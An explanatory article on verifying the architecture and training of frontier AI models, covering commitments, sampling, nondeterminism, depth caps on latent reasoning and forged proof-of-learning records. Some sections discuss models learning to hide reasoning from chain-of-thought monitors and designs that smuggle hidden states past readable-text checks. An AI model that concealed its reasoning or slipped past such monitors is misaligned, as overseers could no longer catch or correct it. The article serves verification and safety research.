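# Verifying which architecture and training method a frontier AI model was built with

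## What does a verifier need to know about a training run?

Verifying AI training means checking, from outside, a developer's account of how it built a model. The developer is whoever trains the model, usually a company, and the verifier may be a regulator, an auditor or another state. Most of the interest is in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, because a government worried about them may want to allow some ways of building them and forbid others. Such a rule would apply to a model's architecture (its layers, how they connect, and whether results loop back) or to its training method (the data, objective, update rule and phases used to set its weights).

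Someone who uses a model over the internet can't see its architecture or training method. Someone with the model's files could see the architecture but not the training method, because the files hold only the end result. So the verifier has to work from evidence about the training itself. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief, lists several things outsiders could already check or would soon be able to, including the amount of computing power, its split between training and use, and the origin of training data. The board judged the techniques then available for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for verification.

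### One run from start to finish

Frontier developers keep most details of their training runs private, so the easiest run to follow is a small one. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published the code, data and intermediate results behind a language model of the same name, which they trained at the company Gensyn. Its architecture is a stack of 24 layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a list of 2,048 numbers. Each layer transforms this list and passes it on, and the last stage turns it into a probability for each of 128,256 possible next tokens. The model has 1.61 billion weights, which are the adjustable numbers that control these calculations.

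A model's weights are random at the start of training. A generator drew OPEN-1B's from a bell curve centered on zero using a single seed, 42, so anyone with the generator and seed can reproduce them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early proposal for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) proposed that every run begin from a known generator and a short seed. Otherwise, a developer could report one long run as several short ones by presenting the final weights of each as the random starting weights of the next.

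Training then repeats one step many times. The software takes a batch of text, about 4.7 million tokens for most of this run, and the model predicts each token from those before it. A score called the loss measures how far off the predictions were. From the loss the software computes the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little. An update rule, or optimizer, then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. OPEN-1B's optimizer also keeps two running averages per weight from earlier steps, so the outcome of a step depends on those as well. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a scheme for certifying training runs, write a step in essentially this form:

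$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = F(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the optimizer's running averages and d for the batch. F includes the architecture, the objective and the update rule. Asking how a developer built a model means asking what F was at every step and what data was used.

Training OPEN-1B took 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens and ran for 27.8 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. The developers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every 100 steps. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each of which restarted from an earlier checkpoint, and a rule against unstable updates skipped ten steps. Frontier runs are much bigger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold for large-scale development at thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months. An honest record of a run that size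 will probably contain more restarts and skipped steps, so a verifier cannot treat every break as suspicious.

All of that is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text in general, and OPEN-1B's documented run stops there. Commercial models then go through post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with openly released weights, describes a fairly involved version. The developers made a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding. Each expert first went through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a reward signal scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Finally, a single model learned from all the experts through on-policy distillation, in which it wrote its own text and shifted its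 probabilities toward theirs. The released model's history therefore has several branches, all of which would be missing from a record of pre-training alone.

A later report from the same developer, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and distillation as the standard recipe, and credits essentially all of the model's gains to better data and practice environments. A verifier who confirmed only the update rule, which did not change, would miss the improvements in data and environments.

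### Claims, from weak to strong

Statements about a run differ a good deal in how much they settle. Roughly from weakest to strongest, a verifier may want to confirm that:

1. The developer used a stated amount of computation. OPEN-1B took about 32,000 chip-hours. A model whose layers loop back on themselves could use exactly as many, so the figure limits the size of the run and leaves the design almost entirely open.
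2. The chips were training a model, or were serving users. Training across many chips means exchanging gradients in bulk, while serving users mostly moves short texts in and out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this contrast by capping the data links between groups of chips. Reinforcement learning blurs it, since much of the work there consists of the model writing text.
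3. The declared run happened as recorded: these starting weights, this data and this F produced these checkpoints.
4. The architecture and training method in the record comply with the rule, whether that rule bans a kind of layer or caps the share of steps spent on reinforcement learning.
5. The released model came from that run and no other.

Baker and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of a declaration from its compliance because a developer can cheat on either. It can declare a run that never took place, or openly declare a forbidden run and hope nobody notices. A compliance check on an inaccurate record is worthless, so the verifier has to check accuracy first.

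To check the claim about the released model, a verifier can easily match the released weights to a final checkpoint once the record is trustworthy. It is harder to show that no other run contributed, because the verifier must account for every large group of chips the developer controls, including any it has not heard of. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheater targets whichever task the verifier does worst, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. They add that methods made for large-scale computing could confirm a rule about 90 percent of a model's training data but not necessarily about all of it, because a violation in the remainder might need little computing. That gap matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers.

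### Fixing the record

A verifier can check a record only if the developer can't rewrite it in response to questions. The usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If a developer publishes the hash today and hands over the file next year, the verifier can hash the file again to tell whether it has changed. A hash published for this purpose is called a commitment. It reveals almost nothing about the contents unless only a few contents are plausible (a single training setting, say), in which case a verifier could hash every guess and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing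 and keep the string secret until it hands over the file.

If one hash covers a whole run, the developer has to hand over the whole run to prove anything about it. A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal only part of it. The developer hashes each checkpoint separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. OPEN-1B's roughly 810 checkpoints would make a tree ten levels high. To show that one checkpoint belongs under the published root, the developer would reveal that checkpoint and ten other hashes, which total 320 bytes, and keep the rest private. Liu and Sharma use related methods. They combine compressed fingerprints of each layer's weights into one hash, and chain the records of successive steps together so that altering an old record breaks every later one.

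A commitment fixes a developer's account of a training run but doesn't show that the account is true. Donaghy and colleagues write that the single hash at the end of their run "definitively proves" that they trained the model as declared, but the hash alone only fixes the declared history. To prove that the training happened that way, auditors have to recompute the steps.

Disguising a training run is harder if the developer has to commit to the data and settings before training begins, as Shavit suggested. The developer would then need a false recipe that produces the right weights, before knowing what those weights will be. Shavit also noted that some forms of reinforcement learning generate their training data during the run, so developers can't commit to it in advance.

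### How many checks are enough

Rechecking a whole run costs about as much as the run did, so verifiers sample. Suppose a fraction f of the items in a record is false. One random check misses with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false item is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1 percent of the items are false, 459 checks give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the record covers eighty thousand steps or a million. Shavit used the same reasoning to estimate how many chips inspectors would need to examine. In that estimate, f is the share of chips that took part in a forbidden run, times the chance that such a chip saved a telltale snapshot of its memory. Shavit calculated that it would take 771 inspections a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching, within 30 days, a run of about 10²⁵ operations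 among 100,000 chips.

These numbers can mislead because the cheater chooses f, the fraction of steps falsified. If only one of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps were false, 459 checks would have about a 0.6 percent chance of finding it, and a verifier would have to recheck 99 percent of the run to have a 99 percent chance. Sampling is therefore poor at catching a brief insertion. It is far better at catching a false architecture, because a developer that trains with one architecture and records another has falsified every step.

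The formula also holds only if checking a false item always exposes it. If a check exposes a false item only half the time, the verifier in the 1 percent case needs 919 checks instead of 459. The random draw also has to come after the commitment, from a source the developer cannot predict. Otherwise the developer can record the sampled items truthfully and falsify the others.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

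A verifier can check a record by recomputing a step, but on real chips the same F and the same inputs often give slightly different outputs. Computers store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. The order in which numbers are added can therefore change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains this with a format of three decimal digits. In that format, adding 1230 + 4 + 4 from the left gives 1230, because 1234 rounds to 1230 after each addition. Adding the two fours first gives 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240. In the lab's demonstration, eight numbers that should sum to zero gave 102 different results, depending on the order.

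A chip adds thousands of numbers by splitting them among many small processors, and several things can change the order in which it adds them. Some operations add each partial result as soon as its processor finishes, so the order varies from run to run even on one chip. According to Thinking Machines Lab, only one operation common in language models becomes much slower when this is avoided. That operation is used to compute gradients, so the problem affects training and not ordinary use. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that for other operations on identical hardware, the software and the shape of the inputs determine the order. Spreading the same work over a different number of chips can also change the order, which is why *CertiSum* (2026) treats repeatability from run to run and repeatability across layouts as separate properties. Donaghy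 and colleagues wanted identical results even on different makes of chip, which may round at different points or draw different random numbers from the same seed.

The differences start in the last digit and grow, because each training step begins from the weights the previous step produced. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. So a verifier who reruns an entire training run and gets a different model has learned little. One who reruns a short stretch from a checkpoint can expect a close match, but has to decide how close is close enough. Developers can remove the problem by forcing a fixed order of operations, though this slows training somewhat. Donaghy and colleagues did so, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) credits DeepSeek-V4 with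 doing it for a frontier training system.

### Who is checking whom

A regulator can require a domestic company to keep records and can impose civil or criminal penalties, but a state facing a rival has only the powers that an agreement grants. In that case the developer may be the rival government itself, which could tamper with chips, attack the monitoring equipment or, in Shavit's example, make several firms each contribute a small part of their chips to one forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart, with the United States and China in mind, argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. Russia accepted similar access under the START arms control treaties, letting American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

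For both settings, Shavit assumes a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but only if it will probably get away with it. Cryptographers had mostly planned for parties that follow the rules but snoop, or for malicious ones that will do anything, and protection against the malicious kind is inefficient. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) proposed the covert adversary as something in between. The paper's measure of protection is a deterrence factor ε, the minimum probability that any attempt to cheat is detected. In the simplest model, a developer that would gain G by cheating undetected and lose L if caught has no reason to cheat once εL exceeds (1 − ε)G. If the loss is nine times the gain, any detection probability above 10 percent is enough.

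Modest sampling can therefore be worth doing. This model of deterrence probably fits a company better than a state. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from a forbidden AI model has an enormous G, and it may doubt that anyone would impose L on it. Deterrence also weakens when a cheat can blame a mismatch on rounding or a faulty chip. In such cases, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier start by requesting clarification, then escalate to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary pauses of the computing cluster. A developer would gain little by refusing to cooperate, since Shavit would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

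## How can a limit on designs be written so that it can be checked?

Even a verifier with full access can't enforce a rule unless it is clear what counts as a violation. Violations are hard to define for AI designs, as a 2026 dispute over how models reason showed.

Leading models work through difficult problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each written step becomes input for the next, so people or other models can read the text for signs of misbehavior. A model could instead carry its reasoning forward as internal states, the lists of numbers inside its layers, without turning them into words. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or "neuralese". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a press report that OpenAI had taken a small step in this direction by using a looped transformer for its Astra model. A transformer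 is the standard layered design for language models, and a looped one runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny the looping but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, a claim that outsiders had no way to check.

Some researchers want to restrict latent reasoning. Some also want to stop developers from training against the chain of thought, which means rewarding or penalizing a model for what it writes there. They worry that a model trained this way may learn to misbehave without writing about it. The first limit would mostly concern architecture, and the second would concern the training method.

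### A list, a cap or a test

A regulator could publish a list of approved designs and forbid everything else. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closest to proposing this. Its sample rules for a treaty between the United States and China would ban frontier models with neuralese architectures and require every AI system to be on a whitelist before deployment, even internal deployment. That whitelist would cover individual systems, perhaps after standard tests, but a regulator could also whitelist designs before training. Checking a model would then mostly mean comparing it with a template. But developers keep changing their designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, has an unusual normalization step in every layer, and another Chinese model, Kimi-K3, uses a nonstandard form of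 attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. A regulator would have to assess each change, which would delay even the harmless ones.

The regulator could instead limit a measurable property, such as how much a model can compute without writing anything readable. Developers could then use any design under the limit. This works only if everyone calculates the same value for the same design.

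A regulator could also require a test result instead of restricting the design. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released the scoring code and most of the datasets OpenAI uses to measure how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning. A verifier would need to know only that the deployed model is the one that passed, not how the developer built it. But the tests come after the developer has paid for the training, and a developer that knows the test questions can train for them.

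The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from September 2026, is closest to a rule about test results. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition doesn't mention architecture or training method. It also covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human-level performance, so a verifier would have to try modifying a model as well as testing it as delivered. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors announced the bill before releasing its full text.

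### Measuring depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) formalizes the property in Pachocki's reply. It defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step.

To make "length" precise, they treat the model as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers. Operations that could happen at the same time count once. Adding four numbers therefore has depth two, because two pairs can be added side by side and then their totals. Adding 4,096 numbers has depth 12. The depth of a network with weights θ is

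$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\,\in\,C}\;\text{length}(P)$$

where C is any reasonably small circuit that computes the same function as the network and P is a path through it from input to output. The size limit on C matters because a gigantic table of ready-made answers could reproduce any function at low depth. For a language model, some points in the circuit count as readable, normally the tokens it writes, and the opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between such points.

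For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of 9. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies a simple nonlinear function (1), for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), for another 4. The output needs only the multiplication (1) and the sum (2), for another 3.

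Brown-Cohen and colleagues automated the count for real models. JAX, a software library for machine learning, can translate a model's code into a list of basic operations. About 75 kinds of operation cover Google's Gemma 3 models, and the researchers worked out the depth of each kind by hand. Their program traces the operations back from the output and adds up the depth along the longest route. This takes a few seconds, while a hand calculation can take hours. The program needs only the architecture, so a developer can run it before training starts.

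No practical method finds the shallowest possible circuit for a large network, so the program gives an upper bound on that circuit's depth. A model complies if its upper bound is below the cap, but a bound above the cap doesn't prove a violation, because a shallower circuit might exist. A sensible rule would make the developer responsible for finding one.

### One transformer, used in two ways

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

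$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and S is the number of tokens the model can take in at once. The brackets mean rounding up. In a transformer with 100 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens, each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so one pass through the model has a depth of 8,600.

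If the model writes a token after every pass, its opaque serial depth stays at 8,600 however long it reasons, because each token can be read. If it instead makes 1,000 passes before writing anything, with each pass starting from the hidden state the previous one produced, the longest unreadable path is 1,000 times as long, at 8.6 million. A model would need 100,000 layers to reach the same depth by stacking layers.

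The two versions have the same list of layers and do nearly the same amount of computing over 1,000 passes, so checking the layer list or the amount of computing would not reveal the difference.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought deeper than 17,000, and estimate that depth in standard designs would grow by about 22 percent a year. If a regulator set the cap at 50,000, ordinary models would take more than five years to reach it, while the model in the example would exceed it by a factor of 172. The exact cap therefore hardly matters for designs that recur on a hidden state through a whole chain of thought. Looped transformers are less clear-cut. If the 100-layer model ran all its layers five times per token, it would reach only 43,000 and comply, although Sheffield and colleagues consider even a doubling of depth equivalent to years of normal growth.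 Astra may well be a borderline case of this kind.

Modest differences also depend on the counting method. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with their program. Sheffield and colleagues, who allow more powerful basic operations and use more shortcuts, got 1,954. The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, so a legal cap would have to name the method, and a claim that one model is within a factor of two of another means little unless the same method produced both numbers.

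Even a fixed method can misjudge a design. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's normalization step repeats a small calculation many times, which adds about 12,200 to the model's depth by Sheffield and colleagues' count. The calculation handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't be doing any hidden reasoning. They call the high count a flaw in their definition and suggest that a company could justify an exception by disclosing how little computing such a step uses. Counting depth works better for designs such as Mamba, which a rule against loops would ban because they normally run as a loop with a hidden state. An equivalent calculation can do Mamba's work mostly in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

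### What counts as readable

All these figures depend on the assumption that written tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to judgment whether they are. They suggest testing whether people or monitors can use the text to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or considering what training shaped the text to do.

Sheffield and colleagues write the limit as four conditions on training. The model must first have learned to produce the tokens by imitating material people can understand, such as prose or computer code. The developer must not later add outputs that the model did not learn this way, train the model to use familiar tokens as a code for some other kind of data, or adjust the model by passing gradients back through the tokens as if they were another internal state.

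Two models with the same layers and the same kind of output can have very different depths. If one reasons in English and the other in symbols it invented during training, every symbol the second model writes adds another full pass to its unreadable path. A verifier can't distinguish the models by architecture alone and also needs evidence about training.

The conditions allow ordinary reinforcement learning to gradually turn a model's English into gibberish without changing the measured depth. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, since nobody can know before training how legible the text will be. A model could therefore satisfy a cap on depth and still write things nobody understands.

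### Promising an outcome or an architecture

In the summer of 2026, researchers debated what kind of commitment AI companies should make. One proposal was an outcome commitment, under which a company would use a model, even internally, only if its monitoring could still catch the model attempting serious sabotage. The argument for it was that people object to latent reasoning because it might defeat monitoring, so a company should be able to keep using it if the company can show that monitoring still works or that researchers can read the model's internal states well enough. An outcome commitment would also cover an ordinary transformer whose written reasoning had become useless to monitors, which a ban on latent reasoning would not. Companies might also be easier to persuade to drop a design once there was clear evidence of harm.

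The case for a commitment about architecture was largely about timing. By the time anyone can test a model, its developer has spent a fortune on it and many people are eager to release it. Every model would bring disputes over whether the test was fair, and there would be pressure to settle them in favor of release. If a model failed, retraining it from scratch would be so expensive that the company would probably settle for a partial fix. Tests also cover only the kinds of misbehavior that someone thought of. The evidence might also come too late. A new architecture could make hidden reasoning improve faster from one generation to the next while changing little in the first model, and the company might depend on the design by the time the trend was visible.

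The timing argument seems stronger for verification between parties that don't trust each other, because an architecture rule gives them something to check before the money is spent. But it doesn't show that depth is the right thing to check. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) studied a Google model that revises a whole block of text over several rounds and passes internal states along with the words. They believe the model keeps most of the transparency benefits of a written chain of thought, although it has a high depth by Sheffield and colleagues' measure. Astra's depth, by contrast, was supposedly close to GPT-4's, yet OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models, according to a passage from its system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the architecture contributed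 to that.

The two commitments can be combined, as one participant in the debate suggested. A cap on depth would stop the most worrying designs before training, and a test would cover the designs the cap allowed.

### Reporting instead of forbidding

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is less strict, and would have companies report depth and explain their choices without setting a limit. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including internal prototypes, so that a company couldn't spend years developing a much deeper design without reporting it. Companies would publish how they calculate depth and apply the same method to open models, so that readers could compare the figures. They would regularly share evidence about how well monitors can follow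 their models, and outside experts would see the unredacted results. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and what evidence would change that view.

Redwood Research argues that third parties could verify the depth figures without seeing the architecture. Interviews with employees, plus a way for employees to report false statements to the third party, could be enough. Companies would accept this much more readily, since the architecture is one of their most valuable secrets. The approach could work for a company whose engineers are free to speak and would notice a false number, but it would be much less reliable against a government that controls the engineers. Running a depth calculator on the real code would provide stronger evidence, provided the verifier knew that this was the code in use.

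In a 2025 position paper, Pachocki and coauthors asked developers to evaluate and report how easily monitors could follow their models' reasoning. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice already turns such reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

### Following the letter of the rule

A developer may be able to build a forbidden computation out of permitted parts. Under a ban on loops, for example, a developer who wanted to run 60 layers twice could instead run 120 layers once, with the second 60 copied from the first. Both versions perform the same computation and have the same depth, which is a good reason to limit depth instead of loops.

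Disguising internal states as text is harder to rule out. Sheffield and colleagues consider a model with an extra network that translates its hidden state into long passages of text, and then back into numbers for the next step. Every step passes through readable words, but if the translation is accurate enough, the words only encode the hidden state, and the model can reason as opaquely as it could without them. A verifier who checked only how the parts connect would approve this design. Sheffield and colleagues classify it as deep because the developer trained the text to encode internal states, so the verifier again has to know about the training.

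The forbidden loop can also be outside the trained network. A network computes one pass, and a separate program, the serving code, controls what is fed into the next. If that program sends back the hidden state instead of the chosen token, it turns the shallow system in the example into the deep one. It might also store internal states in a memory that the model reads days later. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the model's size and the length of its text then no longer limit the depth. Several copies of a model could exchange internal states too. Sheffield and colleagues therefore measure the whole system as deployed. A verifier would need to inspect the serving code along with the model, and check again whenever the code changes. Redwood Research warns that some ways of sharing internal states between models add very little depth, so a depth cap alone wouldn't be enough for groups of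 models.

### Why the format matters

Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953, rules out software that would let a regulator examine any program and always decide correctly whether it breaks the rule. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever produce some forbidden output. Someone could take any other program, discard its output, and add an instruction to produce the forbidden output once it finished. The checker's answer would then reveal whether the original program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine. Rice showed that the same problem affects every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or all lack. Yampolskiy, in *AI and Ethics*, cites a similar impossibility result about telling from a robot's program whether the robot will always obey given rules.

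The theorem covers arbitrary programs, so a regulator could avoid the problem by requiring developers to describe their models in a restricted format, with a fixed set of operations, declared sizes, and a stated maximum for every loop. Any computation written this way must finish, and a checker can trace every path through it. The depth calculator depends on much the same restriction. It works because a few dozen operations cover a whole model, and someone has to supply a formula for any operation it doesn't support.

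A list of approved operations would probably last longer than a list of approved designs, since many new architectures combine familiar operations in new ways. The checker could reject anything unfamiliar until an expert had assessed it, and apply the depth cap to the rest. Developers could also write private training specifications in such a format and prove properties of them without disclosing them. The format can't show that the description matches the program that ran.

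### Why training rules are harder to write

A training method is a sequence of steps, and the harm a rule is meant to prevent may come from many small influences during training.

The narrowest version of the proposed ban on training against the chain of thought would forbid the developer from calculating any reward from the text of the reasoning. That is fairly easy to check, since someone with the training code can trace whether the reasoning reaches the program that assigns rewards. But a model can learn to hide its reasoning even if the developer scores only its final answers, because habits it learns for the answers carry over into the reasoning. A developer might also reject several training runs because a monitor found worrying thoughts in them, and keep the one in which it found none. No single run would break the rule, but the selection would favor models that hide such thoughts.

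A broader ban would catch these cases, but also much that is harmless or even useful. For example, developers sometimes penalize a model for switching languages partway through its reasoning, which can make the text easier to read. Sheffield and colleagues exclude only egregious kinds of training on the chain of thought from their definition. They allow "reasonable" training but advise caution. They admit that this condition is a messy part of the definition and that applying it to new designs would take considerable human judgment. They also discuss dropping the condition and limiting only how many bits a model can output at a time. That would be easier to check, but it would treat a model that reasons in invented symbols as no more opaque than one that reasons in English.

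Ordinary training can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with better pre-training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. A rule against all of this would forbid most of what developers now do to build models.

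Developers also break training rules by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for doing so, and OpenAI found that it had mistakenly graded chains of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for released models. OpenAI saw no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't exclude effects that are harder to measure. Neither company could have given a verifier an accurate account before it discovered the mistake. To enforce even the narrow ban, a verifier would need the reward code for every run that contributed to the model, and evidence that this was the code that ran.

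## Can a saved training record prove how a model was made?

Developers save checkpoints during training. If a verifier starts the declared training code from one checkpoint, feeds it the declared data and arrives at the next checkpoint, that is fairly direct evidence that the developer ran this code. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) builds a scheme on this idea for a different dispute, in which a thief claims to have trained a stolen model and a court has to decide whom to believe. The real owner has the checkpoints from the middle of training, while the thief has only the final weights.

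Since then, researchers have forged such records and improved the checks, mostly assuming the forger stole the model. A developer hiding a forbidden design is a different kind of forger, so only some of the results apply to that case.

### How proof-of-learning works

The developer logs the weights every k steps, the list of training examples in each batch, a hash of those examples, and the training settings, including the architecture, loss, optimizer and learning rate. The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The training data can stay private until the verifier asks for particular batches, because the hashes commit the developer to them.

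The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the developer claims a random start, the verifier applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether the weights could plausibly have come from the stated distribution. In the experiments, a small image-recognition network called ResNet-20 failed the test after seven training steps on average, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one, when both were barely better than guessing. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own record, and so on back to a random start. Otherwise, a thief could train stolen weights for a few more steps and present a genuine record of those steps.

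Next, the verifier picks some of the intervals between checkpoints. For each, it loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the k logged steps and compares the resulting weights W′ with the logged weights W. The interval passes if

$$d(W'_{t+k},\,W_{t+k})\le\delta$$

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance for rounding differences. The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest rerun and much smaller than the distance between two models that different people trained independently. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten categories, this left plenty of room. Rerunning one step gave an error of about 0.1 percent of the distance between independent models. Rerunning the whole training, from the same start and with the data in the same order, ended 96 percent of that distance away.

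Jia and colleagues check the intervals with the largest changes in each epoch, or pass through the training data. This is meant to catch a simple forgery in which a thief trains a new model briefly, then jumps to the stolen weights and fine-tunes them a little. Such a record contains only one false step. In their tests, the jump was about as large as the distance between independent models, so checking the single largest change per epoch exposed it. The same number of random checks would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

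The amount of recomputation depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. The two networks trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps, or 78,000 steps. With a checkpoint after every step, one check per epoch means rerunning only 200 steps, but the developer has to store 78,000 copies of the model. With a checkpoint after every epoch, which Jia and colleagues found accurate enough, the developer stores only 200 copies, but one check per epoch means rerunning the entire training. Checking the largest change in each epoch also needs to be adapted for language models, because they are often trained on most of their data only once, which would leave one check in the whole run.

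### What a genuine record would establish

A genuine training record would reveal details of the architecture that the weights alone can't. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs all of them twice. Its weight file has the same shape as that of an ordinary 60-layer model. But the gradients depend on how the layers ran during training, so a verifier who reran any interval with the ordinary design wouldn't reproduce the logged checkpoint. This is the easiest case for sampling, because every interval would be false. Rerunning an interval with the wrong loss function or optimizer would also fail to reproduce the checkpoint.

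Jia and colleagues also require training algorithms to come from a "known accepted list" or to have their own proof. In an ownership dispute, this prevents a thief from inventing a strange procedure that ends at the stolen weights. A regulator could use the same list to define which training algorithms are allowed.

All of this assumes that nobody can forge a record that passes verification. Jia and colleagues argued that forging one would take at least as much computation as training. Working backward from the final weights, for example, takes at least one gradient computation per step, and in their tests it didn't reach weights that looked randomly initialized. Their argument was a conjecture supported by experiments, and it was soon challenged.

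### Cheaper forgeries

In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) forged training records that passed verification, using less computation than honest training. The forger makes up a series of checkpoints leading from random-looking weights to the stolen model, with each gap smaller than the verifier's tolerance. The forger then alters the training images, invisibly to the eye, until training on them barely changes the model's weights. A verifier who reruns the training from one checkpoint gets almost the same weights back, and these are close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

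Preparing the images makes each forged step take about 31 times as much compute as a real training step, but the forged record can contain far fewer steps. The forgery saves compute only if a record short enough to offset that extra work still passes verification.

| Model and images | Steps in honest training | Forged steps that passed at lower cost | With a faster variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
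| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten categories of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

The forgery also worked when the forger had a slower chip than the owner, and when the two had no training images in common.

Members of the original team disputed part of this. In *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues pointed out that the verifier, not the forger, is supposed to choose how often the developer saves a checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues had used an interval of 100 steps, and the attack failed on CIFAR-100 when the interval was 10. The attack paper also reported rerun errors about ten times smaller than the team could achieve between two machines, which suggested that the attackers had made and checked their forgeries on the same machine.

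The team then broke its own scheme more thoroughly in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). One forgery requires no training at all. The forger reports a learning rate so close to zero that no data could move the model, and creates checkpoints along a straight line from the starting weights to the stolen ones. These records passed even when the verifier reran every interval. Another forgery exploited the rule of checking the largest updates. The forger includes a few genuine, large updates in each epoch and makes up the rest. When the verifier checked five updates per epoch, it chose the five genuine ones every time.

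### Why the tolerance is the weak point

In those tests the tolerance was 0.8 percent of the distance between two independently trained models. A forger can therefore cover that distance in 125 moves, each within the tolerance. An honest record of 78,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100 has 780 intervals, which is more than the forger needs. The verifier looks for steps with errors above the tolerance, so it would not detect any of these moves.

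Lowering the tolerance helps only until honest developers start to fail verification. Rounding errors also change during training (Zhang and colleagues saw larger ones early on), so a single tolerance has to be high enough to allow for the largest errors.

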